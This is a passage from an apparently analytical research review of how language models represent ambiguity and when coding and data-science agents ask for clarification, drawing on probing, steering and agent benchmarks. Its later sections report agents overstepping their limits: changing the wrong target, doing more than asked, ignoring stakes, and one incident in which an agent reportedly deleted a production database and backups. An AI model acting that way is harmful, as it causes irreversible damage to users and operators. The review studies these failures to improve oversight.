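| Gemma 7B | 1 | 95.3% | 92.0% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

SituatedQA consists of questions whose answers depend on a time or place. The same neurons ranked highest in both datasets, and Zhang and colleagues report that probes trained on one also worked well on the other. They conclude that these neurons encode ambiguity in a form that isn't specific to one dataset.

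These accuracies are suspiciously high. If both kinds of error are equally common, the full probes' accuracies on AmbigQA imply a d′ of 2.6 to 3.3. The best detectors that Nahum and colleagues tested, including one built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached at most 0.9. It would be surprising if a single number inside a 7-billion-parameter model did so much better at the same task.

The neuron study's task was easier, though, because its clear questions were rewrites that add details, while Nahum and colleagues used clear questions that people had really asked. In SituatedQA, for example, the rewrite of "Who was the president in 1989?" adds "in Russia". Both of the neuron study's datasets follow this pattern, so a probe that relies on length or added details should transfer between them.

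### A neuron that may measure length

The neuron that Zhang and colleagues found in Mistral 7B, number 2070, had already appeared in a study of a different subject. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few positions hold very large values on a few tokens, sometimes thousands of times larger than typical activations. These values stay nearly constant regardless of the input text. In Mistral 7B, the position with these values is also number 2070.

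Averaging over a prompt would turn such a constant into a measure of length. Suppose the position holds a value M on one token and almost nothing on the rest. Its average over a prompt of T tokens is about

M ÷ T

If M is 300, the average is 30 for a 10-token question and 20 for a 15-token one. A probe given only this average could identify the shorter questions without any information about their meaning.

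The calculation assumes one massive value per prompt. Sun and colleagues found several in Mistral when the text did not begin with a special marker. *House of Cards* (2024) found that with such a marker at the start, as is common, the massive value moved from the first punctuation mark to the marker itself. That would leave one per prompt.

This connection appears in neither the neuron study nor the work on massive activations, so it is an inference from the matching number. It does explain some otherwise odd results. The neuron probes worked from very early layers, exceeding 90% by layer 2 in Gemma, and massive values appear in Mistral at layer 2. A model could hardly have detected by then that a film had both a premiere and a general release, but the length of the prompt is fixed from the start.

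Zhang and colleagues checked for false alarms on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and their neuron probes classified 89% to 99% of them as clear. But quiz questions tend to be long and detailed, so a probe that measured length would also pass this check. A better test would use short, clear questions, such as "Who wrote Hamlet?"

### The shape of a prompt

The same doubt applies to TIPS, in which Jiang and colleagues treat a question's tokens as a cloud of points. Three of their seven measurements describe how the points join into one cluster, and the other four describe loops. On AmbigQA, the three joining measurements alone averaged 78.6%, the same as all seven together, while the four loop measurements averaged 66.7%. So nearly all the useful information came from the joining measurements, one of which partly tracks length.

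The study did not include a plain token count as a comparison. If the clear versions were four tokens longer on average, and lengths within each class had a standard deviation of 2.5 tokens, counting tokens would give a d′ of 1.6 and an accuracy of 79%, almost exactly what TIPS achieved. These lengths are invented, but anyone with the dataset could calculate the real ones in minutes.

Jiang and colleagues also retested the neuron method, using seven neurons and newer models. It averaged 75.5% over eight models. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 73.8%, compared with 88.6% in the original study. The choice of rewrites or layers may explain the difference, but if the results depend that much on these choices, the method is not yet a settled measure of ambiguity.

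### Rewrites are easier than clear questions

*Knowing but Not Showing* helps check all such comparisons because it reports verdicts on both natural clear questions and rewrites. Here are the shares of each that four models called ambiguous.

| Model | Ambiguous originals | Clear originals | Rewrites | d′, ambiguous against clear | d′, ambiguous against rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
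| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 37.1% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 49.4% | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% | 0.13 | 0.57 |

The two Qwen models could barely tell ambiguous questions from clear ones that people had typed, but they could tell both from the rewrites, apparently because of the added detail. They would have seemed to recognize ambiguity about as well as GPT-4.1 if a study had used only rewrites as its clear class. GPT-4.1 called clear originals and rewrites ambiguous equally often.

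These results show that the choice of clear questions can make a model seem able to detect ambiguity when it has almost no such ability. They come from verdicts rather than activations, so they don't prove that the same problem affected the probes.

### How steering works

A probe only reads activations, while steering changes them. Researchers run a model on two groups of questions, such as ambiguous and clear ones, average the activations of each group at one layer, and subtract:

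r = average(ambiguous) − average(clear)

They usually divide r by its length, so that it specifies only a direction, and then add m times the result to the activations while the model writes its reply. A positive m should make the model treat a question more like the ambiguous ones, and a negative m should do the reverse.

Zhang and colleagues calculated their direction by a related method and first applied it only at the selected neurons. They tested ambiguous questions that the models had always answered directly. On AmbigQA, the steered models abstained or asked for clarification on 18.0% (Mistral), 52.0% (Llama) and 13.2% (Gemma) of these questions. Steering every position raised these rates to 68.8%, 62.8% and 53.6%. Reversing the direction turned some abstentions back into answers.

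The neurons affect Gemma's behavior, but perhaps not because they encode ambiguity. Asked who the current prime minister of Iraq is, Gemma named him before steering, but after steering it replied that it had no access to real-time information. The judge is instructed to accept such replies, even though the replies don't identify a second reading or ask the user anything.

If Mistral's neuron does carry massive values, changing it might affect the model in many ways at once. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations to zero in Llama 2 7B, its average score on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. To check for such side effects, the neuron study needed to apply the same steering to clear questions and count how many the model then declined to answer. It instead relies on the assumption that a classifier would turn steering on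 only for ambiguous questions.

Jiang and colleagues got better replies by building a separate steering direction for each question from examples with a similar form. Asked when India conducted "the nuclear test at Pokhran", Llama answered May 18, 1974. After steering, it said that India had conducted several tests and asked which one the user meant. On AmbigQA, 76.2% of Llama's replies were acceptable with this method, compared with 41.5% with neuron steering. But they, too, tested only questions that the unsteered model had handled unacceptably, so we can't tell from these figures how often the steered model would ask for clarification of a clear request.

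### Why careless contrasts mix things together

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, show how much the results depend on the questions used to calculate a direction. They studied three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, a fact the model can't know, and a harmful request. For each, they made 64 pairs of requests that share a template and differ in one slot. For example, "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" is clear, but without "2006" the question could be about either of two films.

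For comparison, they calculated directions from unrelated datasets, as in earlier work on refusal, which took harmful instructions from one collection and harmless ones from another. Such collections also differ in subject, style and length, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences.

Suppose the groups differ by a vector a because of ambiguity and by a vector b for other reasons. Subtracting the averages gives a + b. If a and b are at right angles, the share of a push that goes along a is

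|a| ÷ √(|a|² + |b|²)

The share is 71% if b is as large as a, but it falls to 32% if b is three times as large, and most of the push then changes something else. Adding examples doesn't solve this, because averaging 64 pairs shrinks the random differences between them by a factor of eight but leaves any difference in style between the two whole collections. Using pairs that share a template cancels most of that style difference.

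The results fit this reasoning. In Qwen3-4B, directions from matched pairs changed abstention more than directions from unrelated datasets did. This held for all three reasons for abstaining, whether the researchers added or subtracted the directions. Random directions had no effect.

The comparison somewhat favors the matched pairs, because the test questions came from pairs built the same way. Matching also leaves some cues. Deleting "2006" shortens the question and removes a year, so the direction may partly represent the absence of a year. The researchers made other pairs by replacing a topic with one that has several meanings, which controls better for length.

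Steering along these directions also made the model abstain more on answerable questions. Steering acts much like a change of threshold, as it did for the steered copies in FLIPACT.

### Recognition without refusal

A model may fail to mention a defect it represents because recognizing the defect is largely separate from refusing to answer. Du and Hu tested whether recognizing an impossible question uses the same direction as refusing a harmful one. Across their main tests, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.087, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Thorough safety training therefore doesn't necessarily make models better at declining impossible questions.

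The overlap was higher, at 0.40, with a direction based on replies that did show awareness of the defect. Even so, most of what the model represents about impossibility lies outside the direction associated with acting on it. Du and Hu could not calculate a direction for plain refusals of impossible questions because no set of 50 contained any.

Itai and colleagues found more in common between the reasons for abstaining, since steering along the direction for one reason also changed abstention for the others. The two studies used different questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but we don't yet know whether models have one general mechanism for declining to answer or several loosely connected ones. If there are several, fine-tuning could strengthen the connections between them, as in the looser threshold account.

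### Connecting a classifier to the reply

In *AMBISTEER*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) built such a connection by hand in models that answer questions about pictures. The question "What is the man holding?" is clear if the picture contains one man and ambiguous if it contains three. The words are the same either way, so text length can't reveal whether the question is ambiguous, although something in the picture, such as a crowd, still might.

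They calculated steering directions from pairs of replies to the same ambiguous question, one that acknowledged the ambiguity and one that settled on a single person. Because these replies also differ in length and wording, they made a cleaner version by putting both replies in a multiple-choice prompt and varying only the final letter, A or B. They then checked that the direction did not simply encode the letter. At the layers they steered, the direction separated the two kinds of reply at least 99.2% of the time but identified the letter no better than chance. The cleaner directions also worked more consistently.

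Steering alone had little effect. Qwen3-VL, one of the three models, asked for clarification on 3% of ambiguous questions when only steered, 44% when only told to ask if the question was unclear, and 92% with both. But the combination also made the models ask for clarification on clear questions, and on average they handled only 59.0% of cases appropriately.

The researchers then trained a probe on Qwen3-VL's activations to predict whether each question was ambiguous. It was right 77.2% of the time on one dataset and 93.8% on the other. When the probe predicted ambiguity, they steered the model toward asking or listing the possible answers, and otherwise they steered it away from doing either. The share of cases the model handled appropriately rose to 77.0%.

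This is a working example of the looser threshold account. Qwen3-VL already had the information without further training, and its replies improved once the probe connected that information to them. The other two models are weaker examples because the probe used with them read Qwen3-VL's activations, not theirs. However, a probe that relied on some regularity in the datasets would have improved the scores in the same way.

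### Controls that would answer the objection

Two remedies for cues in training data would also work for probes. Researchers can train a surface-only baseline on token count alone and replace the rewrites with clear questions that people asked.

Neither control rules out a probe that looks for missing qualifiers. For that, researchers need questions in which a qualifier doesn't settle the meaning, and questions that are clear without one:

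| | Clear | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifier present | "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" | "When did the color film *Casino Royale* come out?" |
| No qualifier | "When did the film *Forrest Gump* come out?" | "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" |

Both *Casino Royale* films are in color, so the word "color" doesn't identify which one is meant. A probe that relies on qualifiers or on word count would get two of the four questions wrong. A probe that gets all four right must be using information about the films. The probe should also be trained on one set of films and tested on another, because otherwise it could succeed by memorizing which titles are ambiguous.

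### From the untrained model to the fine-tuned one

The best of this evidence for the threshold account comes from math. After a single instruction, reasoning models asked about far more of the incomplete problems and hardly any more of the complete ones, so they must already have represented many of the gaps. Li and Gu's probe supports this, because it separated solvable from unanswerable problems equally well before and after training. The evidence is much weaker for everyday ambiguity. The models' verdicts on AmbigQA have a d′ of at most 0.65 on the questions alone and about 0.9 with Wikipedia passages attached. The studies with far higher scores used rewrites as their clear questions.

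Even a perfect probe of the model before fine-tuning would not show how fine-tuning changes its behavior. The fine-tuned model might rely on its existing representation of the gap in the request, on the length of the prompt, or on both. Warstadt and colleagues found with RoBERTa that a model can represent the right feature and still follow a surface rule. Running the same probe after fine-tuning doesn't answer the question either, because information can remain in the model without affecting whether it asks for clarification.

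None of these studies probed or steered a model that had been fine-tuned to ask for clarification. A direct test would erase specific information from such a model's activations and measure how often it still asked questions. Researchers could first find and erase the direction that separates short clear requests from long clear ones. If the model then stopped asking about short clear requests, it had been relying on length. They could do the same with the direction that separates clear from unclear requests of equal length. If the model then asked about unclear requests no more often than clear ones, and its replies stayed otherwise normal, it had been using its representation of what was missing.

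## Agents on realistic and high-stakes tasks

Agents act through tools such as a command line, so an agent that guesses wrong can delete a file, not just give a poor answer. Most studies of when agents ask for clarification test general-purpose models, not models fine-tuned on degraded prompts. Their results show what such fine-tuning would have to achieve, but not what it teaches.

One exception is *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train one agent on database tasks and another on software engineering, with feedback on every question the agent asked. The questions' precision and recall both improved on held-out tasks, and each agent also improved in the domain it hadn't trained on. A lower threshold for asking would usually raise recall but reduce precision, so the agents probably learned something else too. The researchers conclude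 that the agents learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty. But better-worded questions could also raise both measures, and the two domains may share cues because their tasks come from the same benchmark.

### Server commands with a vague target

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on server administration with the UnderspecBench benchmark. It has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behavior. Each family has 32 versions of the same instruction, which differ only in wording. They combine four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of precision about the target, and two levels of possible damage. At the vaguest level, a phrase like "the old one" could refer to several objects.

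The researchers turned off the confirmation step that normally precedes each command, then compared the system before and after every run. An agent oversteps if it changes the wrong object or does more than the task requires. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, Codex is OpenAI's, and OpenCode is an open alternative that can run many models. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

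| Agent and model | Acts | Asks | Changes the wrong target | Oversteps, as a share of runs in which it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 44.5% | 13.1% | 56% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 38.3% | 15.8% | 58% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 31.8% | 24.3% | 68% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 10.5% | 20.3% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 1.7% | 31.8% | 56% |

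Haiku in Claude Code asked for clarification in 44.5% of runs and DeepSeek in 1.7%, but both overstepped in about 56% of runs when they acted. If Haiku had mostly asked about the riskiest instructions, we would expect its actions to be safer than DeepSeek's. Its actions did hit the wrong target less often (27% versus 38%), but the comparison is rough because the two models also differ in skill.

The clarity of the target mattered most. The share of the agents' actions that hit the wrong target rose from 9.6% when the instruction named the exact target to 75.1% at the vaguest level. The agents became only slightly more cautious, acting in 70.9% of runs with an exact target and 59.5% of runs at the vaguest level. DeepSeek's rate of acting hardly changed, from 82.9% to 81.3%.

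Every agent asked more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent something concrete to ask about, such as which of three branches the user means. The agents may also have reacted to particular phrases, because the researchers made the variants by swapping phrases in and out of a fixed instruction. An agent that asks whenever an instruction contains "the old one" would show the same trend.

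The software around the model also affects how often it asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex but only 10.5% inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, perhaps by giving the model a dedicated tool for it. So the same fine-tuned model could ask much more often in one product than in another.

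### Greater possible damage has little effect

In UnderspecBench, agents asked questions hardly any more often when an instruction could do more damage. Under the ask-or-act rule they should have, because an agent following it weighs the burden of a question against the risk of a mistake. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and 64.0% when it described a shared or production system, where mistakes spread to other people and are hard to undo. Refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%.

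The lack of change could still fit the rule if a mistake on the contained system were already bad enough to justify a question, because raising the stakes further would then make no difference. But in that case, the agents should have asked about nearly all of the vaguest targets. With a 75.1% chance of hitting the wrong one, a question is worthwhile whenever the mistake is more than about 1.3 times as bad as asking. Deleting the wrong branch is surely worse than that, yet the agents acted without asking in most of those runs.

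Stakes should matter more when the instruction names an exact target. The agents have a 9.6% error rate on such instructions, so asking is worthwhile only if a mistake would be at least ten times as bad as asking. A mistake could easily be that bad in a production database, but might well not be in a temporary folder. In a 2026 incident that Ji and colleagues describe, an agent reportedly working on a test copy of PocketOS's systems deleted the company's production database and its backups.

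These results are limited because the stakes appeared only in the wording of the instruction, turning off confirmations may have implied that nobody was available to answer, and four of the five configurations used small models. Still, fine-tuning on degraded prompts would probably not fix this insensitivity to stakes, because the usual recipe labels a request "ask" or "answer" regardless of how serious a mistake would be.

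### Free questions and penalized questions

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that build statistical models from data. In 51 tasks, it obscures which quantity the agent should predict. One original task asks for the number of bicycle rentals, in a column called "count". The ambiguous version asks for a "value", renames the column "val_1" and adds a decoy, "val_2", with the same spread of values. In 61 other tasks, the paper removes only the description of how predictions are scored.

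When the agents could not ask questions, they predicted the decoy or another wrong quantity in 39% to 63% of the first group of tasks. When they could ask one question before starting, the rate fell to between 2% and 24%, so the missing information caused much of the failure.

Stoisser and colleagues then compared two prompts. A permissive prompt let the agent ask one question or write "NONE". A cautious prompt told it to ask only if the instructions and data didn't settle the matter, and warned that unnecessary questions carried a penalty. Each table cell gives the share of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked a question, followed by the share of clear tasks on which it did.

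| Model | Unclear target, permissive | Unclear target, cautious | Unclear scoring, permissive | Unclear scoring, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98%, 88% | 96%, 2% | 95%, 95% | 16%, 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98%, 51% | 94%, 0% | 100%, 33% | 70%, 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94%, 65% | 33%, 4% | 100%, 87% | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100%, 98% | 51%, 8% | 79%, 87% | 0%, 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100%, 100% | 67%, 2% | 100%, 100% | 5%, 5% |

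The permissive prompt led most models to ask about clear and ambiguous tasks alike, while the cautious prompt reduced asking on both. The main exceptions were the two Gemini models on unclear targets. With the cautious prompt, they asked about nearly every ambiguous task and almost no clear ones. Gemini 3 Flash's d′ rose from about 0.9 to about 3.8, so the cautious prompt must have done more than raise its threshold for asking.

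One possible explanation is that the permissive prompt attached no penalty to questions, so asking one was no longer a sign that the model had detected ambiguity. Averaged over the five models, 45% of runs on clear target tasks produced a question about the user's style preferences, 28% an out-of-scope request, 6% a question that the instructions already answered, and under 2% a question about a real gap. Gemini 3 Flash used its question to request something out of scope, such as modeling advice, in 67% of its runs on these tasks. Under the ask-or-act rule, a question with no penalty is worth asking whenever the answer might help at all, although most of these questions seem unlikely to have helped much.

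The agents noticed unclear scoring far less often than unclear targets. Stoisser and colleagues checked the reasoning and code from runs in which the agents could not ask questions. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the unclear target in 64% of those runs, but no model explicitly noted the missing scoring rule in any run. The comparison is loose because the two sets of tasks come from different sources. Still, two unexplained columns are visibly unclear, while a task without a scoring rule looks complete. Training on visible gaps might therefore not help an agent notice gaps like a missing scoring rule.

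### Telling complete bug reports from incomplete ones

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar ability on 500 real bug reports. Vijayvargiya also led the later study that trained CLARITI. The agent received either the full report or a version that GPT-4o had shortened by removing much of the detail. A neutral prompt said that the agent could ask questions if anything was unclear, and a stronger one said that asking was critical to success. Each cell gives the share of shortened reports on which the agent asked, followed by the share of full reports.

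| Model | Neutral prompt | Strong encouragement | d′ with strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56%, 8% | 82%, 3% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19%, 0% | 90%, 36% | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3%, 0% | 34%, 6% | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69%, 30% | 6%, 4% | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43%, 46% | 94%, 93% | 0.1 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | no questions |

Llama asked more often about both complete and incomplete reports, as it would if only its threshold for asking had changed. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about more incomplete reports and fewer complete ones, which a lower threshold can't explain. DeepSeek-v2 asked less often when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that explored the code for longer before asking would count as not having asked.

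This test should have been easy, because the shortened reports looked very different from the full ones. Real incomplete reports contain more code snippets, error messages and unfinished sentences than the shortened ones. An agent that asks for clarification whenever a report is short and contains no code might do well on this test and still miss many real reports in which someone pasted an error message but forgot to say what should have happened. Even Claude Sonnet 4's d′ of 2.8 may therefore overstate how well it would do with real reports.

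Pu and colleagues tested newer agents on their degraded LHAW tasks and gave them a tool for asking a simulated user questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it in 73% of runs on MCP-Atlas, a collection of tool-use tasks, and 79% of runs on office tasks, but only 11% on programming tasks. Gemini 3 Flash never used it on the programming tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% to 97% of runs in all three settings, and on programming tasks the option to ask raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. How often an agent asks on one kind of task evidently does not reliably predict how often it asks on another.

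They also varied what the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability. Over 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when the user was a supervisor waiting to answer, and 124 when the user was a busy executive. Being able to ask raised its average score by 25.6 points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive. The 142 extra questions therefore added only 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the 124 asked of the executive. When the user was busy, the model seems to have dropped mainly the less useful questions.

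This result is more encouraging than the agents' disregard for damage in UnderspecBench, because the model responded sensibly to the other factor in the ask-or-act rule, the burden of asking a question. But the prompts also contained direct orders, such as "Do not guess" for the supervisor, so the model may just have been following instructions.

### How often coding agents ask in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data from about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, so these results are partly evidence about a model trained to ask, though the report doesn't describe the training data.

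When Claude Code stopped itself, it did so 13% of the time to ask about a vague or incomplete request. It stopped more often to offer the user a choice of approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), and slightly less often to request passwords or other access (12%) or to seek approval before an action (11%). Counting all stops would therefore greatly overstate how often the model asked because a request was unclear.

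Anthropic takes the increase in questions with task complexity as a sign that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments. An agent that detects missing information would ask more on complex tasks, but so would one that reacts to technical vocabulary, or one that asks at random times, because complex tasks take longer. The data don't label which requests were unclear, so nobody can calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate from them.

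The interruptions come closer to providing such labels. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and Claude Code should presumably have asked about some of these gaps. Researchers could review these interruptions to estimate part of the miss rate, but they would overlook every gap that the user didn't notice, and users may notice fewer as they watch less closely. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. However, experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them are probably still watching.

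### What an agent's silence is worth

Users who let an agent decide when to ask are treating its silence as evidence that a request was clear. How good that evidence is depends on the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate FA and the share b of requests that are unclear. Among the requests that the agent doesn't ask about, the share that are unclear is

b(1 − H) ÷ [b(1 − H) + (1 − b)(1 − FA)]

Suppose 20 of every 100 requests are unclear. A model with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% asks about 18 of the unclear requests and 4 of the 80 clear ones. It acts without asking on the other 2 unclear and 76 clear requests, so 2.6% of the requests it acts on without asking are unclear. For a model with a hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, those numbers are 13.2 unclear and 64 clear requests, so the share is 17.1%, only slightly below the 20% it would be if the model asked at random.

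The first pair of rates roughly matches how models trained on VagueBench perform on its own vague requests, and the second roughly matches how they perform on natural questions from AmbigQA. The table applies the same calculation to other results, always assuming that 20% of requests are unclear. It also includes the five open models that *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested on 142 factual questions, each asked with and without the name of its subject.

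| Model and test | Asks on unclear | Asks on clear | Unclear among requests it doesn't ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, unclear target, cautious prompt | 94% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Trained model on VagueBench | 90% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bug reports, strong encouragement | 82% | 3% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, unclear scoring, cautious prompt | 70% | 0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bug reports, neutral prompt | 56% | 8% | 10.7% |
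| Five open models, factual questions | 34% | 2% | 14.4% |
| Trained model on AmbigQA | 34% | 20% | 17.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, unclear scoring, cautious prompt | 5% | 5% | 20.0% |

The hit rate matters much more here than the false-alarm rate. The five open models almost never asked about clear questions, but they missed two-thirds of the unclear ones. Their silence was therefore only slightly better evidence that a question was clear than the silence of the model with ten times as many false alarms. Training a model not to annoy its users could easily make its silence less informative.

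A user can't tell how well an agent detects ambiguity from how often it asks questions. In the two worked examples, the agents ask 22 and 22.8 questions per 100 requests, a difference a user wouldn't notice in daily use. But 82% of the first agent's questions concern unclear requests, compared with 30% of the second's. If an agent often asks for information the user has already given, the user also has less reason to assume a request was clear when the agent doesn't ask.

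The share of unclear requests also matters. If half of all requests are unclear, as in the sample of assistant queries behind VagueBench, unclear requests make up 9.5% of those the better agent acts on and 45% of those the worse agent acts on. The risk also grows over long tasks. If an agent makes ten independent decisions without asking, the chance that at least one involved an unclear instruction is 23% at the better agent's original 2.6% risk per decision, and 85% at the worse agent's 17.1%. Real decisions are not independent, so these figures are only rough.

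The same numbers give a rough guide to how much independence to allow. Suppose checking an action takes a person as much effort as answering a question, and acting on an unclear request always goes wrong. Then checking the actions the better agent takes without asking is worthwhile only if a mistake is more than 39 times as bad as having to do a check. For the worse agent, the threshold is about 6 times. If half of each agent's guesses are right, both thresholds double.

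Of the two agents, the one with the higher limit could reasonably edit documents alone, but neither should delete production data without a check. So an operator shouldn't let an agent decide for itself when to act without asking just because it asked about 90% of artificially vague requests. The operator needs to know the agent's hit rate on requests that people actually send, and needs to limit what it may do without asking according to the possible damage.

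### Relying less on questions

Asking is only one way to prevent harm, and many mistakes are easy to reverse. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. If a user can undo a wrong edit in seconds, an agent that guesses and shows its work may be more useful than one that asks. However, a Claude model made these judgments about single actions, and a long series of reversible edits can still take days to undo. Even a small share of a very large number of actions can include many irreversible ones.

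An agent can also state its assumption and continue, so that the user can correct it, but at present agents rarely do this. When Stoisser and colleagues tested models that had no way to ask questions, no model ended more than 4% of its runs with an answer that invited the user to change an assumption, even when it had noted the ambiguity while working. The open models tested by Sadi and colleagues stated an assumption or noted the missing context in only 5.7% of their answers to questions such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" Their wrong answers to these questions contained hedges such as "I think" about as often as their wrong answers to complete questions, so their tone gave little warning either.

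Stated assumptions may not help enough when a lot is missing. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and gave the questions to three agents that search for sources and write long reports. In three of four conditions, quality fell more in runs where an agent stated an assumption than in runs where it noticed nothing. The agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the gaps were worse, which would explain the difference. The scores also didn't count the benefit of letting the user correct the assumption, so this isn't a fair test of how much stating one helps a user who reads the report and replies.

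In the same study, when the researchers removed every kind of detail, the agent DR Tulu's scores for meeting the user's original need fell by 35% and 44% on two sets of questions. The share of its citations that supported its claims stayed at about 50%, so a reviewer who checked only the sources would have found no new problems, even in a report that answered a different question.

Checks on actions work better when the danger is visible in the command itself. Ji and colleagues recommend that the operating system block or hold commands such as large deletions until someone confirms them, whatever the agent believes about the request. But a command to delete the wrong branch looks just like a command to delete the right one, so the confirmation has to name the branch, and the user has to read it. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission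 requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but users who routinely approve them may not look closely at each one.
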